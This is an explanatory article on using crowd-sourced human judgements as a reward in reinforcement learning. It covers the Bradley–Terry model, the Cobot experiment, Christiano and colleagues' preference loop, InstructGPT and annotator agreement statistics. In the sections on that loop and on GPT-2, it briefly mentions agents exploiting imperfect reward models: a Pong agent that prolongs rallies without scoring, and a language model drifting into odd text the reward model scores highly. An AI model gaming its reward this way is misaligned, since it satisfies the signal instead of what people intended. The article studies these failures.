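# Crowd-sourced human feedback as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, and its reliability

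## Reward that comes from people

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, the behaviour that earns it the most reward. The reward is a number. In the classic applications, a programmer supplies a formula for it, based on, for example, points scored in a game or time taken to reach a goal. Crowd-sourced human feedback replaces or supplements that formula with many people's judgements of what the program did. These *workers*, paid or unpaid, usually work remotely, and the designers know little about their skill, care or aims. Researchers have used such feedback to train simulated robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

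The learning program is the *agent*. At each step it receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which may be zero. The agent's rule for picking actions is its *policy*, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards over time. Since an action may lead to reward only much later, many algorithms also estimate a *value function*, which gives the total reward to expect after taking a given action in a given state.

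Mountain Car, a standard test problem, has all of these parts. A simulated car sits in a valley and must rock back and forth to build up enough momentum to reach the top of a hill. The state is the car's position and speed, the actions are pushes in one direction or the other, and the reward is −1 for every time step until the car arrives. The agent learns to rock the car without being programmed to, because rocking ends the −1 rewards soonest.

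Few goals are so easy to express as a number. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start from the difficulty of specifying a reward that always leads to the desired behaviour, and they treat the reward a designer writes down as only one piece of evidence about the *intended reward*, meaning what people actually want. An agent maximises the formula it has, so it gives no weight to anything the designer forgot. Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a home entertainment system that detects who is in the room and picks a television programme to suit them. The obvious reward is the number of people paying attention, but a reward of 2 doesn't identify which two people are watching, and that is most of what the system needs to learn. Other goals cannot be written as a formula at all, because a designer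 cannot list in advance everything that makes a summary useful or a joke welcome, though most people can judge one when they see it.

### Scores, verdicts and comparisons

People can give feedback in several forms, and the form determines what kind of mistakes appear in it. The most direct form is a score, or a thumbs up or down, for behaviour the person has just watched. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a method for training agents by keypress. TAMER fits a model that predicts the trainer's positive or negative signal for each state and action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted signal. The model does not update when the trainer gives no signal.

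People who give scores do not all use the same scale. Shelton gives the example of an entertainment system that each resident rewards by turning a dial. One resident might habitually turn the dial twice as far as another, but that should not give them twice as much control over the television. Rescaling the dials would not fully solve this, since people may also stretch or compress different parts of the range.

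Workers can also answer a narrower question, whether a particular action was right or wrong in the state where the agent took it. The Advise algorithm relies on labels of this kind, which have no magnitude for workers to calibrate. But a worker has to know the task well enough to judge a single move out of context, and good moves can look bad. In Mountain Car, for example, the right action is sometimes to drive away from the goal.

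The remaining form is a *comparison*, in which the worker sees two behaviours (two clips of a robot, or two answers from a chatbot) and chooses the better one. Workers don't have to agree on a scale or know the ideal behaviour, but a single choice doesn't record how much better the chosen behaviour is. Estimating that difference takes many comparisons and an assumption about how people choose.

### From choices to a reward

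The usual assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Suppose each behaviour has a score R, which stands for how good it is. Then the probability that a worker prefers behaviour A to behaviour B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(R(A) − R(B))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Under this model, people make mistakes often when two behaviours are nearly as good as each other, and rarely when one is plainly better.

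The *rationality coefficient* β sets how strongly a worker's choices follow the scores. When β is large, the worker almost always picks the behaviour with the higher score. When β is zero, the worker picks at random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) limits β to zero and above and describes it as the worker's precision, but the formula also allows negative values. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse behaviour, perhaps from malice or from having misread which button means "better". Unlike random choices, this worker's choices can still help identify the better behaviour, provided that somebody notices they are reversed.

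Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to a choice from any set of options, not only pairs, with each option's probability proportional to e raised to β times its reward. They derive it by assuming only that a person settles for good enough, making choices that come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. The probability distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions has this form, and a wider margin gives a smaller β.

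Designers run the model backwards. They have the choices and want the scores, so they train a *reward model*, a network that assigns a score to any behaviour, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison, with y = 1 if the worker chose A and y = 0 if the worker chose B, it is

loss = −[y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)],

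where P is the model's predicted probability that A wins. Training adds this up over all comparisons and adjusts the network to bring the total down. The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as its reward.

Take two answers from a chatbot, and suppose the reward model currently gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and everything else follows from the β that the designer assumes:

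| β | Predicted chance that the worker picks A | Loss if the worker picks A | Loss if the worker picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.31 |

With β = 1, a vote for A widens the gap less than a vote for B narrows it, in the ratio 0.27 to 0.73, because a vote for B is more surprising. If 73 of 100 workers choose A, these changes balance at a gap of ln(73/27), about 0.99. Training therefore recovers roughly the right gap, even though the workers only choose between A and B and never rate how much better one is.

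If the scores really are 2 and 1, then A is the *true label*, the answer that the intended reward would give, and the 27 workers who chose B recorded the reverse. The probability of such a reversal is the *flip rate*, ε. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it falls from 27% at a score gap of 1 to under 2% at a gap of 4. On an easy pair, with a gap of 4, a vote for the worse answer shifts the scores about 55 times as much as a vote for the better one, because under the model it is strong evidence that the scores are wrong, even though the likelier cause may be a worker who wasn't paying attention.

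One fix is to assume a minimum rate of careless answers. The *Survey* describes a variant from Christiano and colleagues (2017) in which the worker follows the formula 90% of the time and answers at random the other 10%. The assumed chance of a wrong answer is then at least 5%, even on the easiest pair, so no single answer can add more than about 3 to the loss.

β is usually assumed rather than estimated, and the *Survey* notes that the standard model sets it to 1. Comparisons alone cannot determine its value, since doubling every score and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged. Estimating it requires some behaviours whose reward is already known. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple* (2022) reports, from both theory and experiments, that setting β too high is particularly damaging to the inferred reward. This is as one would expect, because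 with a high β the learner treats people's mistakes as considered opinions.

### Cobot, an agent with 254 trainers

An experiment from 2000 gives a better idea of how a crowd gives reward than the formulas above, which model a worker's choices with one adjustable source of error. It took place in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990, where users moved between rooms, talked, and acted on one another with typed verbs such as "hug". Cobot, a software agent, had been there since September 1999. It spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held between five and twenty people, and answered questions about who interacted with whom, but only when someone addressed it. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues wanted it to act unprompted in ways that people would find useful or amusing. They judged that hand-written rules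 would be inaccurate and soon go out of date, so they let the users supply the reward.

Cobot had nine actions. It could stay silent, start a topic (four variants), begin a "roll call" (two variants), comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. A roll call is a LambdaMOO word game in which people sign up to a sentiment. Cobot chose an action every few minutes on average. Anyone present could type "reward" or "punish", and Cobot also counted, at a lower weight, verbs users already used to show approval or disapproval, such as "hug" and "spank".

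Cobot credited feedback to its most recent unprompted action, and the learning algorithm then passed credit back to earlier states and actions in the usual way. But Cobot also replied when people spoke to it, and some users may not have known that their feedback trained only its unprompted actions. A hug for a good reply was therefore credited to whatever Cobot had last done unprompted. Cobot's developers accepted these errors as noise.

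Cobot kept a separate value function for each user, learned from that person's feedback alone, and combined the policies of whoever was in the room. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) explain why in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, the fuller account of the project. People differ, so the identity of the person giving a reward matters from the start. Feedback was also scarce, at fewer than 700 training examples a month, and a single function for the whole community would have had to represent the presence or absence of some 250 people. Finally, the team expected a few users to give far more feedback than the rest and did not want them to control Cobot's behavior for everyone in the room.

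They refer to Shelton for the method of combining users. His scheme gives each person present the same total voting weight, however large the rewards they hand out, and the agent's policy is the average of the votes. The algorithm places each person's votes where they serve that person best given everyone else's, and repeats this until no votes change. It is designed so that nobody could then do better by lying about what they want. Shelton's own tests used only small simulated problems.

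Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions, and users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. The feedback came from 254 users. Of these, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer and 15 gave it 50 times or more, including one, "User M", who gave it 594 times.

For most users the learned policy ended up close to uniform, so Cobot had found no clear preference. The paper attributes this to too little feedback, and perhaps to users who had no strong or consistent preferences. Cobot learned a good deal about a few dedicated trainers. User M liked roll calls, and the policy for User M chose them with probability 0.99. User S preferred comments on the mood of the room, and the policy for User S chose them with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 under a uniform policy. When either of them entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that person's preferences,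 and it shifted back when they left. Some preferences also depended on circumstances. For example, User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had just been several.

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which in an ordinary reinforcement learning experiment would mean failure. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that tastes change, so something people enjoy in May may annoy them by July, though they admit this is hard to quantify. The second is that people stop giving feedback once they are satisfied. Users M and S both gave feedback less often even as Cobot came to match their preferences. The total amount of feedback, positive and negative combined, also fell, which fits a loss of interest in training better than it fits growing annoyance. However, two users are weak evidence for a general claim about human trainers.

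Rising expectations may be a further cause. Jeon and colleagues later modelled a thumbs up as a hidden comparison between what the agent did and what the person expected it to do. Under this model, praise for the same behaviour becomes less likely as expectations rise, even if tastes never change. Knox and Stone similarly conjectured, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards. Neither idea accounts for silence, the most common response in the Living Room. A standard learning algorithm treats silence as a reward of zero, whether the user is contented or absent.

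The Cobot experiment cannot provide an error rate because there was no independent record of what people wanted. The researchers compared the learned policies with the rewards people gave, and the two matched closely for Users M and S. The researchers also considered the experiment virtually impossible to repeat.

### What "unreliable" can mean

Researchers who call crowd feedback unreliable may mean any of several problems, and fixing one can make another worse.

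An *independent error* is a mistake that one worker makes regardless of what the others do, such as a slipped finger, a lapse of attention, or a hug meant for a different remark. Bradley–Terry noise is of this type, and combining the choices of several workers reduces its effect. If each worker picks the better answer with probability 0.73, the majority of three picks it with probability 0.82, and adding more workers raises that probability further.

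A *shared error* is a mistake that most workers make on the same item. Suppose a chatbot's answer is well written but contains a false date that only three workers in ten would catch. A majority vote of three workers then picks the better answer only 22% of the time, compared with 30% for a single worker, and a reward model fitted to the votes learns, with growing confidence, that the false answer is better. A single β for all items cannot express this, because it only scales how often people miss the better option. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β from item to item with the expected reliability of the feedback, so that suspect comparisons count for less. This limits the damage, but someone still has to identify the suspect items, and setting β to zero discards the votes without revealing which answer is better.

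Workers may also want different things. User M wanted roll calls and User S did not particularly want them, and neither was mistaken. In such cases the notion of a true label no longer applies, since there may be no single intended reward. In one of Shelton's simulations, an agent moves around two loops joined at a junction, and one person rewards it for going round the left loop while another rewards it for the right. If the agent pools the rewards by adding them, it settles into one loop and never has any reason to visit the other, so one of the two people gets nothing. Under Shelton's voting scheme, the agent picks a direction at random each time it reaches the junction.

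Disagreement over aims and random error can produce identical data. Seventy-three votes for A and 27 for B may come from 100 people who share one goal and make mistakes at the rate the Bradley–Terry model predicts, or from 73 people who firmly want A and 27 who firmly want B. If each person answers only once, a designer cannot tell the two cases apart from the votes. Asking the same people the same question again would partly separate them, because people who make random mistakes will often change their answer, while people with firm preferences will mostly repeat it.

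## How remote workers' answers become a reward

Cobot learned from a few hundred signals a month, but an agent learning an Atari game may need thousands of hours of play, and paying people to watch all of it would cost far too much. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) avoided this cost by asking people about less than 1% of what the agent did. The answers trained a reward model, which scored everything else. The team tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games, mostly with contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. OpenAI later adapted the method for language models.

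### The collection loop

The contractors start by comparing clips of an agent that acts at random. After that, four things go on at the same time:

1. The agent acts. The reward model scores each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total.
2. A program cuts the agent's latest behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and chooses pairs of clips to send out.
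3. A contractor watches both clips and picks the better one, or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
4. The reward model trains again on the answers collected so far.

These steps run in parallel, so the agent keeps training on the current reward model while contractors evaluate new clips. Requests for their feedback become less frequent as training goes on, and in the robot tasks the rate falls to half its initial value after two million time steps.

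Contractors judge whole clips, but the agent needs a reward at every step. The reward model therefore scores each step, and the Bradley–Terry formula compares the two clips' total scores. An Atari clip has 25 steps, and a single answer doesn't show which of them made the difference. The reward model can only learn this from many comparisons in which similar steps appear alongside different ones. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two totals together, and the program discards any pair marked "can't tell".

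The program trains three reward models, each on a different random sample of the same answers, and the agent's reward is their average. To choose which pairs of clips to send out, the program draws about ten times as many candidates as it needs, has each model predict the winner, and picks the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the three models give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, the answers so far haven't settled which clip is better, so a new one should help. If all three give 50%, they agree that the clips are about equally good, and the program skips the pair.

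Christiano and colleagues call this rule a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. It can also miss errors that workers share. If most workers prefer the wrong clip in some situation, all three models will tend to learn the same wrong score, and because the models agree, the program is unlikely to select clips of that situation again.

The researchers also tried collecting all the answers at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally went on and on. As an agent improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged, and a reward model that captures only part of the goal can then reward the wrong behavior.

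### What the contractors did

Contractors were instructed to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in the clips. A short guide defined "better" for each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the better clip was the one in which the robot's centre moved further right, with height as the tiebreaker. For Ant, a four-legged robot, standing upright came first and speed second. Contractors on the Atari tasks first had to play the game for five minutes. Under the guide, a clip that began after the player had died counted as average play, but a clip that showed the death was bad.

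These rules are specific enough to leave little room for taste. A contractor who prefers a Hopper moving left has made a mistake, whereas Cobot's users could want different things without anyone being wrong. The researchers also adjusted the tasks to suit human judges. For example, they removed the robot tasks' standard penalty for large torques because nobody can see torque in a video.

Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average. Each robot task used 700 human answers and each Atari game used 5,500, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The team estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

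### People against a perfect judge

All of these tasks have a programmed reward, which the team hid from the agent. This let the team compare the human workers with a simulated one that always preferred the clip with the higher programmed reward.

| Task | Human answers | Result compared with simulated answers | Researchers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks, typically | 700 | From half as efficient to equally efficient | None given |
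| Ant | 700 | Clearly better | The instruction to prefer an upright robot guided learning |
| Atari games, mostly | 5,500 | Similar or slightly worse, often on a par with 40% fewer simulated answers | Mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, uneven pace of work |
| Qbert | 5,500 | Worse; the agent never beat the first level | Short clips of this game are confusing |
| Enduro, a driving game | 5,500 | Better, and better than standard training on the game's own score | Contractors rewarded any progress towards passing a car |

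The evidence for any single task is limited. Each result with human feedback comes from one training run, while the results with simulated feedback average three or five runs. For two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the researchers gave the feedback. The experiment also can't separate the three explanations for the Atari shortfall. If contractors worked in bursts, the reward model would have received many answers about a few stages of training and few about the rest, which would hurt performance even if every answer were right.

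In Enduro, the contractors did better than the simulated worker because they departed from the programmed reward. If the car passes no one in either clip, the game awards no points in either, and the simulated worker answers "tie". A person can see that the car is catching up in one clip and prefers that clip. This answer is wrong by the game's score, but it helps the agent learn to score. The error rate against a programmed reward is therefore an imperfect measure of how useful someone's feedback is.

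With 1,400 simulated answers, agents in the robot tasks surprisingly did slightly better than agents trained on the real reward. This is probably because the reward model assigns some reward to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. In the published version, Christiano and colleagues add that side effects of reward scaling or of the training settings may also have contributed.

The paper's best-known result is a Hopper that learned to do backflips, a behaviour that had no programmed reward. Teaching it took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, so the result shows what careful judges can teach but does not test whether contractors could do the same.

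### A fixed chance of a random answer

Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers by assuming that 10% are random. Half of those land on clip A by luck, so the predicted chance that the worker picks A becomes

P′ = 0.9 σ(R(A) − R(B)) + 0.05.

Suppose that workers do behave this way and that clip A is vastly better than clip B. About 95 in 100 will choose A. Fitting the plain model to these votes gives a gap of ln(95/5), about 2.9, between the two scores, however large the real difference is, because a larger gap would predict fewer than five votes for B. The extra term already accounts for those five votes, so the gap can grow.

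The term also changes how strongly a stray vote affects the scores. In the table, A leads by the gap shown and one worker votes for B. The pull is the slope of the loss at that gap, which determines how strongly the vote reduces the gap.

| Score gap | Predicted chance of a vote for B, plain | The same, with random answers | Pull of that vote, plain | The same, with random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
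| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 27% | 29% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

With the random-answer term, the pull of a wrong vote rises a little as the gap grows and then fades, because carelessness becomes the likelier explanation. At a gap of 4, a wrong vote outweighs a right one by about 14 to 1, instead of 55 to 1. The term also weakens accurate corrections. If the reward model has wrongly put A ahead by 8, each accurate vote for B barely moves it.

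The 10% rate of random answers is an assumption, and it is the same for every worker and every pair. The team reports that the term helped in early experiments, but their published tests, which remove other parts of the method one at a time, do not include a run without it. The term also covers only errors that are equally likely to favor either clip, so it does not account for a contractor who misreads the instructions and consistently chooses the wrong one.

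### From clips to written answers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the loop to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The model had to continue a passage in a cheerful or vivid style, or summarise a news article or Reddit post. Workers hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, picked the best of four texts at a time, so they compared more options for each prompt they read. The reward model gave each text a single score.

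That score was only part of the reward. A language model can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly, so the team subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

reward = r − κ ln(π/ρ).

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the current model writes this text, ρ is the probability that the original model would have written it, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. If the current model is ten times as likely to write a text as the original model was, the reward for that text falls by 2.3κ. The penalty keeps the current model close to the kind of text that workers have judged, where the reward model's scores are most trustworthy.

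The team compared two ways of collecting answers. In *online* collection, workers judge the current policy's output throughout training, as in the original loop. In *offline* collection, they judge only the original model's output, and they finish before training starts. For the style tasks, 5,000 offline answers worked as well as online ones. For summaries, with 60,000 answers from each method, workers preferred the online model's output to the offline model's on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles in the main results, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The size of the advantage is uncertain because results varied considerably between training runs and the team could not afford to repeat the runs with human workers.

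Online collection was also hard to run, because a bug in any part of the system stopped all of it. It also threatened reliability, since some of a poor worker's answers might already have trained the reward model by the time Scale AI identified that worker. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the best compromise was to work in batches: collect a large set of answers, train the reward model, freeze it while the policy trains, and then collect the next set from the new policy. This leaves time to check answers before the reward model trains on them.

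Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) followed this plan in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and released about 65,000 comparisons of summaries. They hired workers because they could not make so many comparisons themselves, recruiting them through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling services and giving them regular feedback. They defined a good summary as one they themselves judged good. The project therefore treats the researchers' opinion as the true label, and a worker is reliable to the extent that their answers match it.

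OpenAI later trained InstructGPT, a set of models, to follow users' instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. This is an efficient way to collect data, but the comparisons are not independent. If a contractor misreads one answer out of nine, the mistake can affect all eight comparisons that involve it. The reward model overfit when the team shuffled these comparisons together as if they were separate data, so they trained it on each ranking as a unit.

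Most of the InstructGPT comparisons involved answers from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so the process was closer to offline collection than to the 2017 loop. The standard for a "better" answer also became less consistent. Contractors had to guess what a prompt's writer wanted without seeing the context. They put helpfulness first when labelling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so a contractor who followed the instructions perfectly both times could choose different answers.

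Most of the comparisons went to only one contractor each, for cost reasons. This seems to be common practice. *MultiPref*, a public dataset, has four judgements of every pair of answers, and *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps one of the four at random for training to imitate typical data collection. With a fixed budget, collecting second judgements means covering fewer pairs. But with only one judgement per pair, there is no second judgement to help reveal a mistake. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a second contractor would often have disagreed with the first.

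### What is lost without worker identifiers

Each record that Christiano and colleagues used for training contains two clips and the worker's choice between them. InstructGPT's reward model trained on a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Neither format records who made the choice, and the training formula treats all the choices as if one person had made them. A dataset can easily include this information by giving each worker an arbitrary number. If it doesn't, nobody can recover the information later.

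The most obvious problem with not knowing who gave which answer is that the team cannot find and delete the answers of a worker who turns out to have clicked at random. Nor can anyone estimate which workers deserve more trust. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do so by estimating how often each worker gives each possible answer when the true preference is A, B or a tie.

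Identifiers also show whether people contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks at pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people scored responses. The median PRISM participant gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs, and the median PluriHarms participant did so on about a third. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since the prompts were not identical. Without identifiers, all of them would look like disagreement between people.

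Researchers can also use worker identifiers to test whether a reward model has merely learned the habits of the people whose answers it was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The small drop suggests that most of what the models learned carried over to other people, at least those hired in the same way. Researchers who receive the data without identifiers cannot repeat this test.

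Finally, identifiers show who contributed most. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of answers from 3,603 people in five countries. The median participant completed 26 conversations and the most active completed 249. As with Cobot's User M, a few enthusiasts can count for many times more than everyone else, and a designer who wants to limit their influence first has to know which answers are theirs. But identifiers are of little use if each worker gives only a handful of answers. To keep enough answers from each person, *ResponseRank* builds smaller training sets from MultiPref by adding one worker's answers at a time instead of sampling single answers.

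### Who supplies the judgements now

By 2026, much of the paid work had moved from quick choices by general workers to longer tasks by specialists. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor, which recruits such specialists, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and that its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. A dermatologist could earn up to $250 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* lists Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as similar brokers.

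凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a contractor under the pseudonym Katya. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. One task took several hours, compared with 3 to 5 seconds for Christiano's contractors, and other workers reviewed the result. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the work was for. On her next project she rated real conversations between users and a chatbot, which is closer to the older kind of work.

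Expert workers may still give careless answers. A contractor in Bianet's report said that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that pay was withheld for tasks that ran over. This is one person's account, but such pay rules reward speed. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to do the judging, and a spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors doing so. Some judgements recorded as human in a dataset may therefore come from a chatbot.

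Designers still use large crowds when they want a range of opinions. Community Alignment told its participants to follow their own views instead of a rubric, whereas Christiano's contractors had to follow a rubric. A product's users can also supply comparisons when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks which they prefer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) is about learning from this feedback. Users know what they meant by their question, which the InstructGPT contractors had to guess. But users have no instructions to follow and no pay to lose if they click carelessly.

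Language models now do much of the judging in research datasets. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a common type of training set, a mixture of eight public sources with about 796,000 samples. GPT-4 judged the three sources that make up 45% of the samples. Three sources judged by human annotators make up 23%, one judged by Reddit users 12%, and a collection of reasoning problems the remaining 20%. Once the sources are mixed, training gives GPT-4's choices the same weight as people's unless the designers track where each choice came from.

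These proportions describe one research mixture, and the mix behind commercial models may be quite different. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers differ greatly in how they choose workers, word instructions, and check and combine answers, and that they often explain these choices only in part or not at all in their technical reports.

An agent can learn some tasks by trial and error without a human judge. For example, a program can check whether code compiles and prints the right output. As 凤凰网 explains, a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy has no such test, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write criteria to use instead. A contractor who picks the wrong clip spoils one comparison, but a mistake in a criterion affects every answer that a person or program later grades with it.

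## How accurate workers are, and how that is measured

Researchers need to know the correct judgments to count a worker's mistakes. In a simulated robot task, the programmed reward gives every comparison a true label. Most comparisons of chatbot answers have no true label, so researchers check whether workers agree with one another, or whether the same worker makes the same judgment on another day. These checks are easier to run, but they miss mistakes that workers share or that one worker repeats.

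### Accuracy, agreement and consistency

*Accuracy* is the share of a worker's answers that match the true label. Designers want this figure most, but the Enduro result showed that its usefulness depends on the reward used to set the true labels.

*Agreement* is the share of items on which two workers give the same answer. It can be measured without knowing the true labels, but some agreement happens by chance. Two workers who choose between two clips at random agree half the time, and two who each say "yes" to 90% of items without looking agree 82% of the time.

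*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this luck:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement, and C is the agreement the two workers would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If both workers pick the left and right clips equally often, C is 50%, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. *Fleiss' kappa* extends the measure to more than two workers.

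*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that alpha suits crowd data because it allows for missing answers and for workers who contribute unequal amounts. On a rating scale, it can also treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

Correcting agreement for chance can mislead when one answer is rare. Two people checked 200 pairs of test items for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that remember their users' preferences. One accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Their chance agreement was also 99.5%, which makes kappa zero. That doesn't show they were careless, because a single rejection gives almost no evidence about whether they would recognise a bad pair. In a milder case from *Rubric-Calibrated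 Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, a similar statistic that depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.846.

*Self-agreement* is the share of items on which a worker gives the same answer when asked again. It helps distinguish random mistakes from firm preferences. But a worker who misread the instructions may repeat the same wrong answer, and one who remembers the earlier answer may repeat it without thinking.

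### What 73% agreement implies

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Suppose that each of them has the same accuracy, p, on every comparison, and that their errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Setting the agreement rate to 0.73 gives p = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2, or about 0.84. Two workers who disagree on 27% of comparisons would each be wrong on 16%. The equation has a second solution, 0.16, which describes workers who usually pick the worse answer. This is rarely plausible, but the agreement rate cannot rule it out.

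The 84% estimate doesn't require workers to be equally skilled. If researchers pair them at random from a large crowd, 84% is still the crowd's average accuracy. Differences between items matter more. If every worker recognizes the better answer on 46% of comparisons and guesses on the other 54%, agreement is again 73%, but accuracy is also 73%. So if workers do no worse than guessing on any item, their accuracy is between 73% and 84%.

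That lower limit does not hold when workers share errors. The table below assumes that all workers pick the wrong answer together on some share of the comparisons and make independent errors on the rest. Agreement is 73% in every row.

| Comparisons that every worker gets wrong | Accuracy on the others | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| 10% | 82% | 73% |
| 20% | 79% | 63% |
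| 30% | 74% | 52% |

Collecting more answers would show which comparisons are unanimous, but a researcher needs at least a sample of items with known answers to tell which unanimous verdicts are wrong.

### Published error and agreement rates

Direct measurements of accuracy are scarce. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) cites human error rates of 12% to 37% and gives most of its simulated workers error rates between 15% and 40%. The first range comes from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019). The researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare recordings of a program playing eight Atari games. Each game had 12 recordings, and they collected six answers for each pair. They kept the majority answer and dropped pairs without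 a clear majority, which left between 54 and 59 pairs per game.

The majority vote of six workers was wrong on 11.9% of pairs in Breakout, 37.0% in Beam Rider and 41.4% in Enduro. The quoted range leaves out Enduro. Single workers probably did worse. If their errors were independent and all pairs were equally hard, the majority's 88% accuracy in Breakout would correspond to single workers who were right only about two-thirds of the time. But Brown and colleagues regarded their figures as a worst case, because some workers may have clicked at random.

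For written answers, most published figures are agreement rates, and they have changed little since InstructGPT. Researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarisation project also agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with an outside group on 209 pairs of answers, with "same" as a third option. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the rest, one group preferred an answer and the other chose "same".

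Two studies from 2026 report almost the same agreement rates. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, pairs of annotators agreed on 72.1% of their choices (Fleiss' kappa 0.421). In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and agreed 71.4% of the time (kappa 0.428). Their kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.503) and lowest for the arts (0.348), as one would expect if some of the disagreement is about taste. The tasks and annotators differ so much between the two studies that the similar figures may be a coincidence.

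The second of these papers treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the experts' answers. That is correct only if the experts were guessing wherever they might disagree. If they instead made independent errors at a constant rate, each was right about 83% of the time, so a model that always gave the true label would match a single expert's answer about 83% of the time and the majority of three even more often. The paper's model, which reached 66%, may therefore have much more left to learn than the paper suggests.

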